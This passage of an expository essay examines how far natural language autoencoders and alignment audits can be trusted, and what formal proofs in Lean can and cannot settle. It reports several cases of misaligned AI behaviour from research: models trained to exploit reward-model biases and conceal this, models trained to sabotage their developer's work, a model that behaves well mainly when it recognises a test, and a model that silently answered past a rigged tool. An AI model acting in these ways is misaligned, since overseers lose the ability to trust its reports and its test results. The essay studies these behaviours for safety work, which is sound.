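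False details can be informative too. One of their texts gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description included "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell", which are wrong but sound enough like the real name to help the reconstructor. An independent researcher found the same pattern in an NLA for another open model, Qwen 3.6-27B. About 90 per cent of the specific names, numbers and quotations in its descriptions were not supported by the text, but replacing them with others of the same kind reduced the FVE by 0.219. Rewriting the general remarks about topic and style reduced it by only 0.072.

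### Training an autoencoder on falsehoods

If false details can help reconstruction, an NLA might work with hardly any true ones. In an experiment that Lek and colleagues cite, researchers tested this by changing the summaries Claude wrote for the warm start. They used Anthropic's code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights.

The researchers first tested irrelevant changes. They added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, assuming that Qwen has no views on Carthage. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, but reinforcement removed it within the first 100 of about 780 rounds of training. Then they asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves. After 200 rounds, only 0.6 per cent of descriptions still mentioned the city. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, so words that didn't help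 the reconstructor left less room for useful ones.

For the main test, they told Claude to make statements that were related to the text but entirely false. One text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, and Claude wrote that the art came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The researchers trained one NLA from false summaries like this and another from normal ones. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how accurate their claims were about 1,000 new texts:

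| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Accurate claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Accurate claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from falsehoods learned to reconstruct almost as well as the normal NLA, but over 99 per cent of its claims were still wrong. Training also made the normal NLA's claims less accurate. So an FVE of about 0.7 is almost no evidence that an NLA's descriptions are true, much as a plausible saliency map is little evidence of faithfulness if a random network can produce one too.

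The researchers suggest two explanations. The first is that a few true statements are enough. Even when Claude was supposed to be lying, it nearly always quoted the text's final word correctly, and the last paragraph of a description usually concerns that word. *Some observations about NLA explanations* had already suggested that this paragraph matters most for reconstruction. When the researchers trained an NLA only on the last paragraphs of Claude's normal summaries, it reached an FVE of 0.67.

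The other explanation is that the falsehoods follow a pattern. For example, a verbalizer might always write "fox" for rabbits and "rabbit" for foxes. Every description would be false, but a reconstructor that had learned the swap could recover the activation perfectly. Claude's falsehoods may have varied with the text in a similar but less obvious way. The two explanations could both be right. Under the first, readers may be able to find out which parts of a description to trust, but if the second is right, the words may also carry a lot of information that no reader can extract by taking them literally.

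This was one small, fairly old model, and the researchers trained on 20,000 documents instead of Anthropic's 100,000. The Opus 4.6 NLA made far more accurate claims, perhaps because a more capable model makes a better verbalizer. Yet its FVE, 0.61, was lower than that of either small NLA, which is further evidence that the score doesn't measure accuracy. Given these differences, the experiment doesn't show that descriptions of Claude's activations are mostly false.

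### Picking out a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the test itself is the problem. A verbalizer might write that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The first claim may be all the reconstructor needs to find the right activation. The second claim is the actual explanation, and it could be false without making the reconstruction any worse.

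Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to measure this difference by using a released reconstructor to turn competing descriptions into activations and checking which came closest to the real one. The right description came closer than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim changed to something false, the original came closer only 60.2 per cent of the time. With 35 such comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that could easily be chance. The experiment also had a weakness, because Denamganaï treated the verbalizer's own description as the true one. Since verbalizers invent so much, some comparisons may have been between two false descriptions.

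A good explanation should also help people predict what a model will do in new circumstances. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from mistakes and other surprising behaviour that models showed in ordinary conversations. For example, Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When an investigating AI renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently misled it.

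Karvonen and colleagues then asked other AI agents to predict whether changes like this would affect the behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also consult an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a verbalizer trained to answer questions about activations. None of the three tools made the predictions more accurate. The NLA's descriptions often mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that affected the behaviour. The test was hard because the agents weren't allowed to run experiments, but the results suggest that NLA descriptions are much better at listing what is present in an activation than at explaining what the model does with it.

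### Whose knowledge is it?

A verbalizer is itself a language model with extensive knowledge. If it describes an activation as being about Paris and adds that Paris is in France, the fact about France may come from the target model or from the verbalizer. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) try to separate these sources in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, first published in 2025. They define privileged information as information that someone can get from a model's internal states but not from its input or by questioning it.

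Li and colleagues first looked at a common test, in which a verbalizer reads activations and answers questions about facts, such as which currency a country uses. A trained verbalizer based on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, got 64 per cent right on average. The same language model also got 64 per cent right when it saw only the original text, so a high score on this test is not evidence that a verbalizer has access to privileged information. In another experiment, they trained a model to recover the input text from the activations, and found that answering from the recovered text often worked about as well as verbalizing.

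Li and colleagues then invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained the target model on their biographies. The verbalizers had never seen these facts, so they could get them only from the target's activations. They answered none of the questions correctly. Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, giving the facts to the verbalizers but not to the target. If the verbalizers had been describing the target, they should have scored zero, but they gave the "right" answer between 12 and 50 per cent of the time. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but a guess isn't a report of the target's knowledge either.

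Verbalizers may still be able to read a target's knowledge despite these results. When Li and colleagues trained a probe to find the invented facts in the target's activations, it was right only 18 to 38 per cent of the time, so those activations may have contained little for a verbalizer to find. They also tested methods older than NLAs, on models with about 8 billion weights. But an NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, so the two models contain mostly the same knowledge, which makes it even harder to tell which model's knowledge a description reflects.

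Another difficulty is that asking a verbalizer a direct question suggests what the answer might be. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that such systems still invent things and give vague answers. In an informal test in *Activation Oracles* (2025), an oracle caught two of three factual errors in a model's description of the film *Her*, but the simpler method of asking the model itself about its statements worked about as well.

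### Rewarding better descriptions

Lek and colleagues think part of the problem is that the usual loss doesn't reward some useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a description correctly narrows this to left or right. The reconstructor must still choose one direction. If it chooses left, the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, averaging 2. The average would also be 2 without the description, so the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and informative statement.

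Flow-NLA, an alternative to ordinary NLAs, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description. If the copy points somewhere between up and right, a description that narrows the answer to left or right is enough to identify it as right, so the verbalizer is rewarded. On three open models, the descriptions remained about as useful as those from ordinary NLAs, but the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 78–84 per cent to 61–73 per cent. This is a clear improvement, though most claims still lacked support.

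The researcher who studied Qwen 3.6-27B rewarded accuracy more directly, by checking whether the names and numbers in a description appeared in the text. After 800 more training steps, the share of names and numbers that appeared there rose from 12 to 42 per cent, and the FVE didn't fall. But a verbalizer can earn this reward by getting better at recovering the text, which the researchers already have.

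*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) separates reading an activation from answering questions about it. One model reconstructs the text without seeing the question, and another answers using only that reconstruction, so the question can't influence the first model's output. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes training the target model so that its activations are easier to decode. It also distinguishes the usual reconstructor's score from that of an independent reconstructor, which couldn't have learned a private code alongside the verbalizer.

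All these methods check descriptions against the text or the activation, but to check a claim about what a state does, researchers need to intervene on that state. Šekrst and Geld suggest using the method from the rhyme experiment as a routine test. If editing a claim doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support the claim, and researchers should mark it as unverified. If the edit does change the reconstruction, they can add that change to the model's activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim implies.

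### Agents that test their own explanations

Some AI systems already carry out interventions of this kind. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces an agent called HyVE that explains circuits after someone else has located them. For each component, it studies the activations, proposes a role, and writes and runs code to test the proposal, for example by removing or patching the component. If the result counts against the proposal, the agent tries another.

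Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on 84 small networks with known circuits, containing 163 components in total. One network calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". Its first component marks each "x", and its second averages the marks. HyVE had to assign each component to one of five general roles, describe what it did, and work out the task of the whole network. They ran it with four different language models:

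| Language model | Right role | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Right task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

The scores for roles are less impressive than they look, because an agent that gave every component the most common role would be right 44 per cent of the time. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best model scored only 0.59. The stronger models usually proposed sensible roles, but they often designed incomplete tests, wrote code that failed or never reached a conclusion. The agents also did fairly well on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, which had learned the task in ordinary training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of the circuit's ten components.

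Because HyVE's code and results are available, its explanations are easier to check than a verbalizer's. The agent may still misjudge its own evidence, but a person can rerun an experiment and see whether it supports the conclusion.

### What one description supports

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether a risky treatment is safe, and the chatbot says yes. An NLA describes an activation from just before the answer as "medical advice, question about the Harris clinic, user hopes for reassurance". What should someone who reads this description believe?

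The theme is probably right, but the reader could see that from the conversation. The name of the clinic is more likely wrong than right, and the reader can check that in the conversation too. The remark about reassurance is more interesting, but nothing in the conversation can confirm that the model represented the user that way. Nobody knows how often verbalizers are right about such representations. Šekrst and Geld recommend assuming that verbalizers are wrong about them at least as often as they are wrong about the text, which for the open models would mean most of the time.

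The remark is still a good reason to investigate. A researcher could change it to "user wants the facts", add the resulting difference to the activation, and see whether the chatbot still answers yes. They could also try random changes of the same size, and ask the question again as a user who hopes to hear that the treatment is dangerous. If the answer changed to match the user's hopes each time, the reader would be justified in believing that those hopes affected it, even if "hopes for reassurance" was only a rough label for the state. The chatbot's "yes" would then no longer be a good reason to think the treatment is safe, though it might be.

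## What may an auditor conclude from what interpretability finds, or fails to find?

A description such as "user hopes for reassurance" can justify a closer look at one answer, but an alignment audit covers a whole model. Auditors investigate the model, often before its developer releases it, for goals and habits that the developer did not intend. They then have to say what they believe about the model, including whether it has problems that they looked for but did not find.

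An auditor's verdict on an ordinary model is hard to check because nobody knows what problems the model has. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which one group plants a problem in a model and others try to find it.

### A planted objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues described one such game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even if users would not like it. Reward models are the networks that grade a language model's answers during training.

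They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from a liking for chocolate in recipes to a dislike of telling people to see a doctor, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this. It also acted on the other five, which suggests that it had learned the objective behind the biases and not just 47 separate habits.

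Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and the research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights March 25* reports their results. Two teams could use sparse autoencoders, and both quickly found features related to reward-model bias, which led them to the objective. A third team had no autoencoders but could search the training data and write the start of the model's replies. It began a reply with what looked like the model's private notes on what not to mention, and the model's continuation revealed the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts and read replies, as an ordinary customer can, and did not find the objective.

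Four teams are too few to compare methods, and the success with autoencoders is weaker evidence than it seems that auditors can read a model's reasoning. Trenton Bricken and colleagues later repeated the game with AI auditors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these auditors succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have helped mainly by letting auditors search for incriminating text. A model could acquire a bad objective without any document that describes it, and such a search would then miss it.

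### Agents as auditors

Human auditors can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the planted objective 13 per cent of the time. It often fixed on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Both figures may be inflated, because the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent.

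Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions of activations would help an auditor who couldn't see the training data. They trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on generic text, without the invented documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the original game. To win, the auditor had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting the biases of reward models, not just list the model's odd habits.

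Anthropic reports that auditors with the NLA won 12 to 15 per cent of the time, while those without it won less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. These rates aren't comparable with the earlier 13 and 42 per cent, because the auditor and its set-up were different. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read descriptions of its activations throughout the reply, and found some that mentioned known reward-model biases.

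This is evidence that the descriptions help, but the auditor still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. It also had an advantage few auditors would have, because the researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown objective wouldn't know which layer to read.

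The NLA's verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so it had also learned from the invented documents, and its mentions of reward models might have come from that training. This hardly matters for discovering the objective, because the audited model had learned the same information. But it weakens the further claim that the model was representing those biases while it wrote the recipe.

Whether the descriptions helped also depended on which data the auditor could search. They helped auditors who could search all the training data, but not those who could search only the text from the first stage of training. That text included the invented documents, and these auditors found them almost immediately by searching for "reward model".

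Anthropic has also released AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, which lets researchers compare tools on more than one target. The most effective tools there used a second model to write varied prompts for the target. Interpretability tools helped mainly with the easier targets, and some produced accurate evidence that the auditing agent failed to use.

### Replies in Russian

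When researchers plant a problem in a model, they can check an audit's findings against what they planted. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers had no known answer to compare against, so they had to find other ways to check what the descriptions suggested.

Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian after a user mentioned vodka. The word doesn't seem to explain the reply, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to Russian in descriptions of activations from before the word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when they changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions repeatedly referred to that language long before the model used it, and hardly ever to other foreign languages.

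The model seemed to have become fixated on working out each user's "real" first language. The researchers guessed that some training examples were faulty, with the prompt translated into English but the reply left in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to look for slight signs of a foreign speaker and answer in that person's language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

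Anyone can read those examples without trusting the NLA. Finding them also supports the NLA's descriptions, because a false account of the model's reasoning would probably not have led to such a specific and correct prediction. The discovery doesn't quite prove that the faulty data caused the replies. Training a copy of the model without those examples would test that directly.

Another case from the audit shows that an independent check can support only part of an explanation. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. They mentioned deception only when it gave its answer, so the researchers concluded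 that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the sum, and they outweighed the feature for the tool's answer. This is good evidence that the model relied on its own earlier answer. The evidence that it had no plan to deceive is much weaker, because it is largely that the earlier descriptions didn't mention deception.

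### Did the model know it was being tested?

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The test is whether Claude will blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined, and nothing in its written reasoning suggested that it doubted the story. But a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

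If the description is right, the model's good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence about what it would do with a real Kyle. The researchers can't look for a suspicion directly, as they could for the faulty training data, so they changed things that should make the model more or less suspicious and checked whether the descriptions changed too. Someone could test an unlabelled thermometer in the same way, by moving it between warm and cold water without knowing the exact temperature of either.

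For each conversation, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies and generated a description at each. A grading model then judged whether any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test or benchmark. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model 97 per cent of the time.

They first compared tests with ordinary use. These are some of the rates that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and Anthropic report:

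| Conversations | Share with a description that mentions a test |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems | 26% |
| A test of whether the model does damage while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, Claude Code | 4% |
| Real use of the claude.ai chatbot | under 1% |

The 4 per cent was two conversations out of 50, and both were about designing tests. Ten of the 16 tests the researchers tried had a rate above 5 per cent. In seven of those, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

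Next, they changed the activations. They took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that said the model was being tested and on a similar prompt that didn't, then added or subtracted this difference in new conversations. In all six experiments where they tried both, descriptions mentioned a test more often after they added the difference and less often after they subtracted it.

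Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts from eleven tests to sound more like real requests. One chemistry question changed from a list of measurements with four possible answers to a friendly message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know what it was. The rate for the rewritten prompts was the same or lower in all eleven tests, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

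Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect unspoken awareness of being tested. There is good evidence that the descriptions respond to something related to tests, but the verbalizer might recognise the format of a famous benchmark from the activation and infer for itself that this is a test. Rewriting the prompt would also remove that clue. The experiment with the added pattern is harder to explain this way, because the prompt stays the same. However, it shows only that the verbalizer can read the pattern, not that the pattern is a belief that affects what the model does.

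The percentages don't estimate how suspicious the model is either, as the researchers say. A conversation is counted if even one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. If the descriptions were independent, only about 0.6 per cent of them would need to mention a test to produce a rate of 26 per cent.

The method can also miss suspicion. In the blackmail test, suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the model's written replies than in the descriptions. Part of the reason is that the replies were thousands of tokens long. If a suspicion takes up 10 tokens out of 5,000, a random sample of 50 will miss it about 90 per cent of the time. But even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. An auditor who found no suspicion in the descriptions would therefore have learned little about whether the model was suspicious.

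### What a clean audit leaves

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective. The audit detects 60 per cent of hidden objectives and gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of models without one. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have a hidden objective, and the audit catches 60 of them and misses 40. Of the other 900, it wrongly accuses 45 and passes 855. So 895 models pass, 40 of them with a hidden objective, and the probability after a clean audit is

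40 / (40 + 855) ≈ 4.5 per cent.

That is less than half of what it was, but it is a long way from zero. It also depends heavily on the detection rate, which the auditor may not know:

| Detection rate | Chance of a hidden objective after a clean audit | After an alarm | After an alarm that a separate check confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.6% | 31% | 92% |
| 60% | 4.5% | 57% | 97% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% | 98% |

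The last column assumes that the check (for example, a search for faulty training data) confirms half of the true alarms and 2 per cent of the false ones. With a detection rate of 60 per cent, it would confirm 30 true alarms and about one false one. The tool's detection rate makes little difference once the check has confirmed an alarm, but the risk after a clean audit is about seven times as high at the lowest detection rate as at the highest. The check must rarely confirm false alarms. If it confirmed 20 per cent of them, the probability that a confirmed alarm is true would fall from 97 per cent to 77.

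Published detection rates vary at least as much as those in the table. If the auditing agent that won 13 per cent of the time had the same 5 per cent false-alarm rate, one clean run would lower the probability of a hidden objective only from 10 to about 9 per cent. With the pooled detection rate of 42 per cent, it would fall to about 6 per cent. Those games used a single model that did have a hidden objective, so they don't show how often the agents would report one in a model that had none.

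In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. A researcher had two hours to study about 2,100 test conversations that an automated agent had produced with each model, and correctly classified all five. The audit examined the models' behaviour, not their activations. Catching all three saboteurs is encouraging, but it is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a detection rate as low as 37 per cent.

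The agent's report identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent nearly always flagged sabotage by the other two in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which contained milder misbehaviour. A clean report therefore doesn't mean that the audit found no problems.

A second clean audit helps only if it would catch some of what the first one missed. If two independent audits, each with a 60 per cent detection rate, both came back clean, the probability would fall to about 1.9 per cent. If the second audit used the same tool and missed the same models, the probability would stay at 4.5 per cent.

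The detection rate may also be lowest for the models that matter most. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell to zero. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, this was because the model had become better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern for test awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The subtraction might have affected the model in other ways, so 8 per cent isn't necessarily how often it would misbehave in real use. But given this result, the perfect score is no longer a good reason to expect good behaviour outside the tests.

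### How far to rely on it

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for a test that works something like a brain scan and has a high probability of revealing problems in a model, such as a tendency to deceive or to seek power. Developers would use it alongside their other methods, much as doctors use scans to diagnose a disease and then to see whether a treatment is working. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

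A scan of this kind would be valuable because it might detect, from a model's activations, that the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. But doctors know how far to trust a clear scan because they have compared many scans with what later happened to the patients. Auditors can check their scans only against objectives that were deliberately planted in models, and these may be easier or harder to find than objectives that arise in ordinary training. Until auditors have better comparisons, Amodei's argument is a good reason to develop the test but not to trust a clean result from it.

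Anthropic's interpretability team is more cautious about its present tools. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team has shifted from trying to understand networks fully to safety work that could help within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

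False alarms are a bigger problem for a monitor than for an audit, because few conversations contain serious misbehaviour. Suppose it occurs in 10 conversations out of a million. A monitor with the same 60 per cent detection rate and 5 per cent false alarm rate would catch six of them and flag about 50,000 harmless ones. It would need a far lower false alarm rate, or a quick second check, before people could investigate what it flagged. NLAs also take too much compute to use on everything, since they generate around 500 tokens to describe a single activation. Training a model against any interpretability tool can also make the tool less effective, because the model may learn to avoid detection instead of changing its behaviour.

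Nanda thinks interpretability could well demonstrate that a model is misaligned, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). Finding no misalignment is weaker evidence of alignment if the method detects 20 per cent of misaligned models than if it detects 90 per cent, but the rate is unknown, so the warning is sensible. Barez and colleagues likewise list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of relying on interpretability for safety.

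In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues announced that they had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems whose solutions they could test on today's models. A companion post from Google DeepMind says interpretability is good at producing unexpected insights but weak at being complete or precise. The team therefore aims for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". For instance, if a model put a security hole into the code that monitors it, they would want to know whether it was scheming or had made a mistake.

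An investigation like this can provide evidence that a model did not intend harm, as well as evidence that it did. Suppose the model had misread the name of a function, and it wrote safe code whenever researchers gave the function a clearer name. This would be positive evidence for an innocent explanation, which is much stronger than having looked for signs of scheming and found none. It would justify the belief that this security hole was a mistake, though the model might still have an unrelated hidden objective.

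## What can a proof settle that an explanation cannot?

An auditor who traces a security hole to an innocent mistake has good evidence for that explanation, but another experiment could still count against it. A mathematical proof is more certain, because if its assumptions are true and every step is valid, its conclusion can't be false. AI models now prove their own conclusions in mathematics, and such a proof shows that the conclusion is true, however the model reached it. Researchers have also proved theorems about small models, and these can show how well a model performs a task.

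### Checking a proof without trusting its author

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work. But if someone proposes 83 and 97, a single multiplication shows that they are right, no matter how they found the numbers. Proof assistants let people check mathematical proofs in a similar way.

Sheng and Fu studied short proofs written in Lean, a language in which a person or an AI writes a proof as computer code. Lean expands the code into a proof object, a complete record of the argument, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows a fixed set of logical rules. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that errors in the software that produces the proof object therefore can't make a false theorem pass. People can also export the object and check it on another machine. In *Lean*,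 a set of MIT lecture notes, Freer and Subramanian (2026) consider this design a natural fit for AI because the kernel can check proofs from an untrusted source.

The model's track record then hardly matters. People can believe the theorem even if the model's first 999 attempts failed and the kernel accepted only the thousandth. By contrast, they believe AlphaFold 2's next prediction because its earlier ones were right. In Reichenbach's terms, the model is used for discovery and the checked proof for justification.

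People can be justified in believing a theorem whose proof nobody understands yet. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a formally verified, AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute calls this historic but expects that reaching a rigorous human understanding of the proof will be arduous.

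### Is it the right theorem?

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI described the manuscripts it was announcing as "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

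The five members of the Yang–Mills committee did not need to check each logical step of OpenAI's proof. Douglas and colleagues wrote in early November that they were comparing the definitions and problem statement with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the Lean version with the informal one. After checking this first submission, they published *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) on 25 November, in which they described the hard question as "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on, which no proof checker would detect.

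A theorem can be weaker than the claim someone meant to prove. Suppose someone wants to prove that there is a prime number greater than 100, but writes the formal statement as "there is an odd number greater than 100." A proof that uses 105 as its example would be valid, even though 105 isn't prime.

Errors in a formal statement can be easy to miss. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This version is false because 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the kernel would reject any proof of it. An error that made the statement trivially true would be more dangerous, because the kernel would accept a proof. For example, if someone corrected the statement but accidentally also required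 n to be less than 3, no numbers would meet all the conditions, and the theorem proved would have nothing to do with Fermat's.

The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Hardly anyone can check the formal statement, which depends on definitions that take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Xena has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the most complicated definitions. Xena thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is evidence because many mistakes in the definitions would have made the statement false and so impossible to prove, but it gives less protection against mistakes that make the theorem easier.

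Sometimes the theorem in the code is not the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove a 1960 conjecture about multiplicity in algebra, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary in the paper. A reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code would wrongly think the computer had checked the proof of the conjecture.

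Comparator, a tool described on Reservoir, Lean's package index, checks whether a solution proves a given theorem using only permitted axioms. Someone first states the theorem in a file and lists those axioms. The check stops an AI from substituting an easier theorem, but a person still has to judge whether the original statement means what they think it does.

### Bugs in the checker

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but Lean's proof-checking kernel accepted it, as did a recent, now outdated version of Nanoda, a separate checker written by someone else in another programming language. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), traced the failure to two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to inspect one expression, and the proof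 put something there that Nanoda wrongly accepted.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble and knows of no case where one caught an error of this kind that the kernel missed. De Moura points out that the false proof needed two distinct bugs, and that Nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before anyone reported Lean's. An up-to-date copy of Nanoda would have caught the error. Still, two checkers protect less well against an author who searches for a proof that fools both than against one who makes honest mistakes. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless asked to, though AI models had become very good at finding them.

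Breitner responded by building con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote most of it under Breitner's close supervision, and mathematicians used it to check the Riemann proof. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the consistency proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but it assumes that the set theory behind it is consistent, and Lean's official kernel had to check the proof. The compiler, which turns con-leche's code into a program the computer can run, might also have bugs, so Breitner made a second version in another language with its own compiler. Someone who believes a checked theorem still relies on a few general assumptions, so it isn't obvious that a proof ends the regress. But thousands of other proofs test the same assumptions, while trust in one model's explanation may rest on evidence about that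 model alone.

### The written proof may be a different one

An AI often writes an argument in ordinary mathematical language before it or another system translates the argument into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the written argument isn't necessarily correct when the Lean version passes, because a system that has to produce a valid Lean proof may change the argument until Lean's kernel accepts it. They say this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up". In their analysis, the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

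The theorem can still be true, just as a pupil can get 17 × 6 right after making two mistakes that cancel out. The check justifies believing the conclusion, but not believing that the written steps lead to it, let alone that they record how the model found it. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose in every case. This rules out an automatic translator that works perfectly on every text, but not a careful translation of a particular text.

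Translating a proof into formal language can also improve the written argument. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) supervised AI agents for 63 days while the agents formalised an important theorem in quantum computing, writing all 126,367 lines of Lean. The agents worked from a shared plan and reviewed each stage to guard against "statement drift", where the formal theorem gradually departs from the intended one. Formalising the proof revealed faulty conditions and error bounds in the published version, and strengthened the main result.

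### Proving how well a network works

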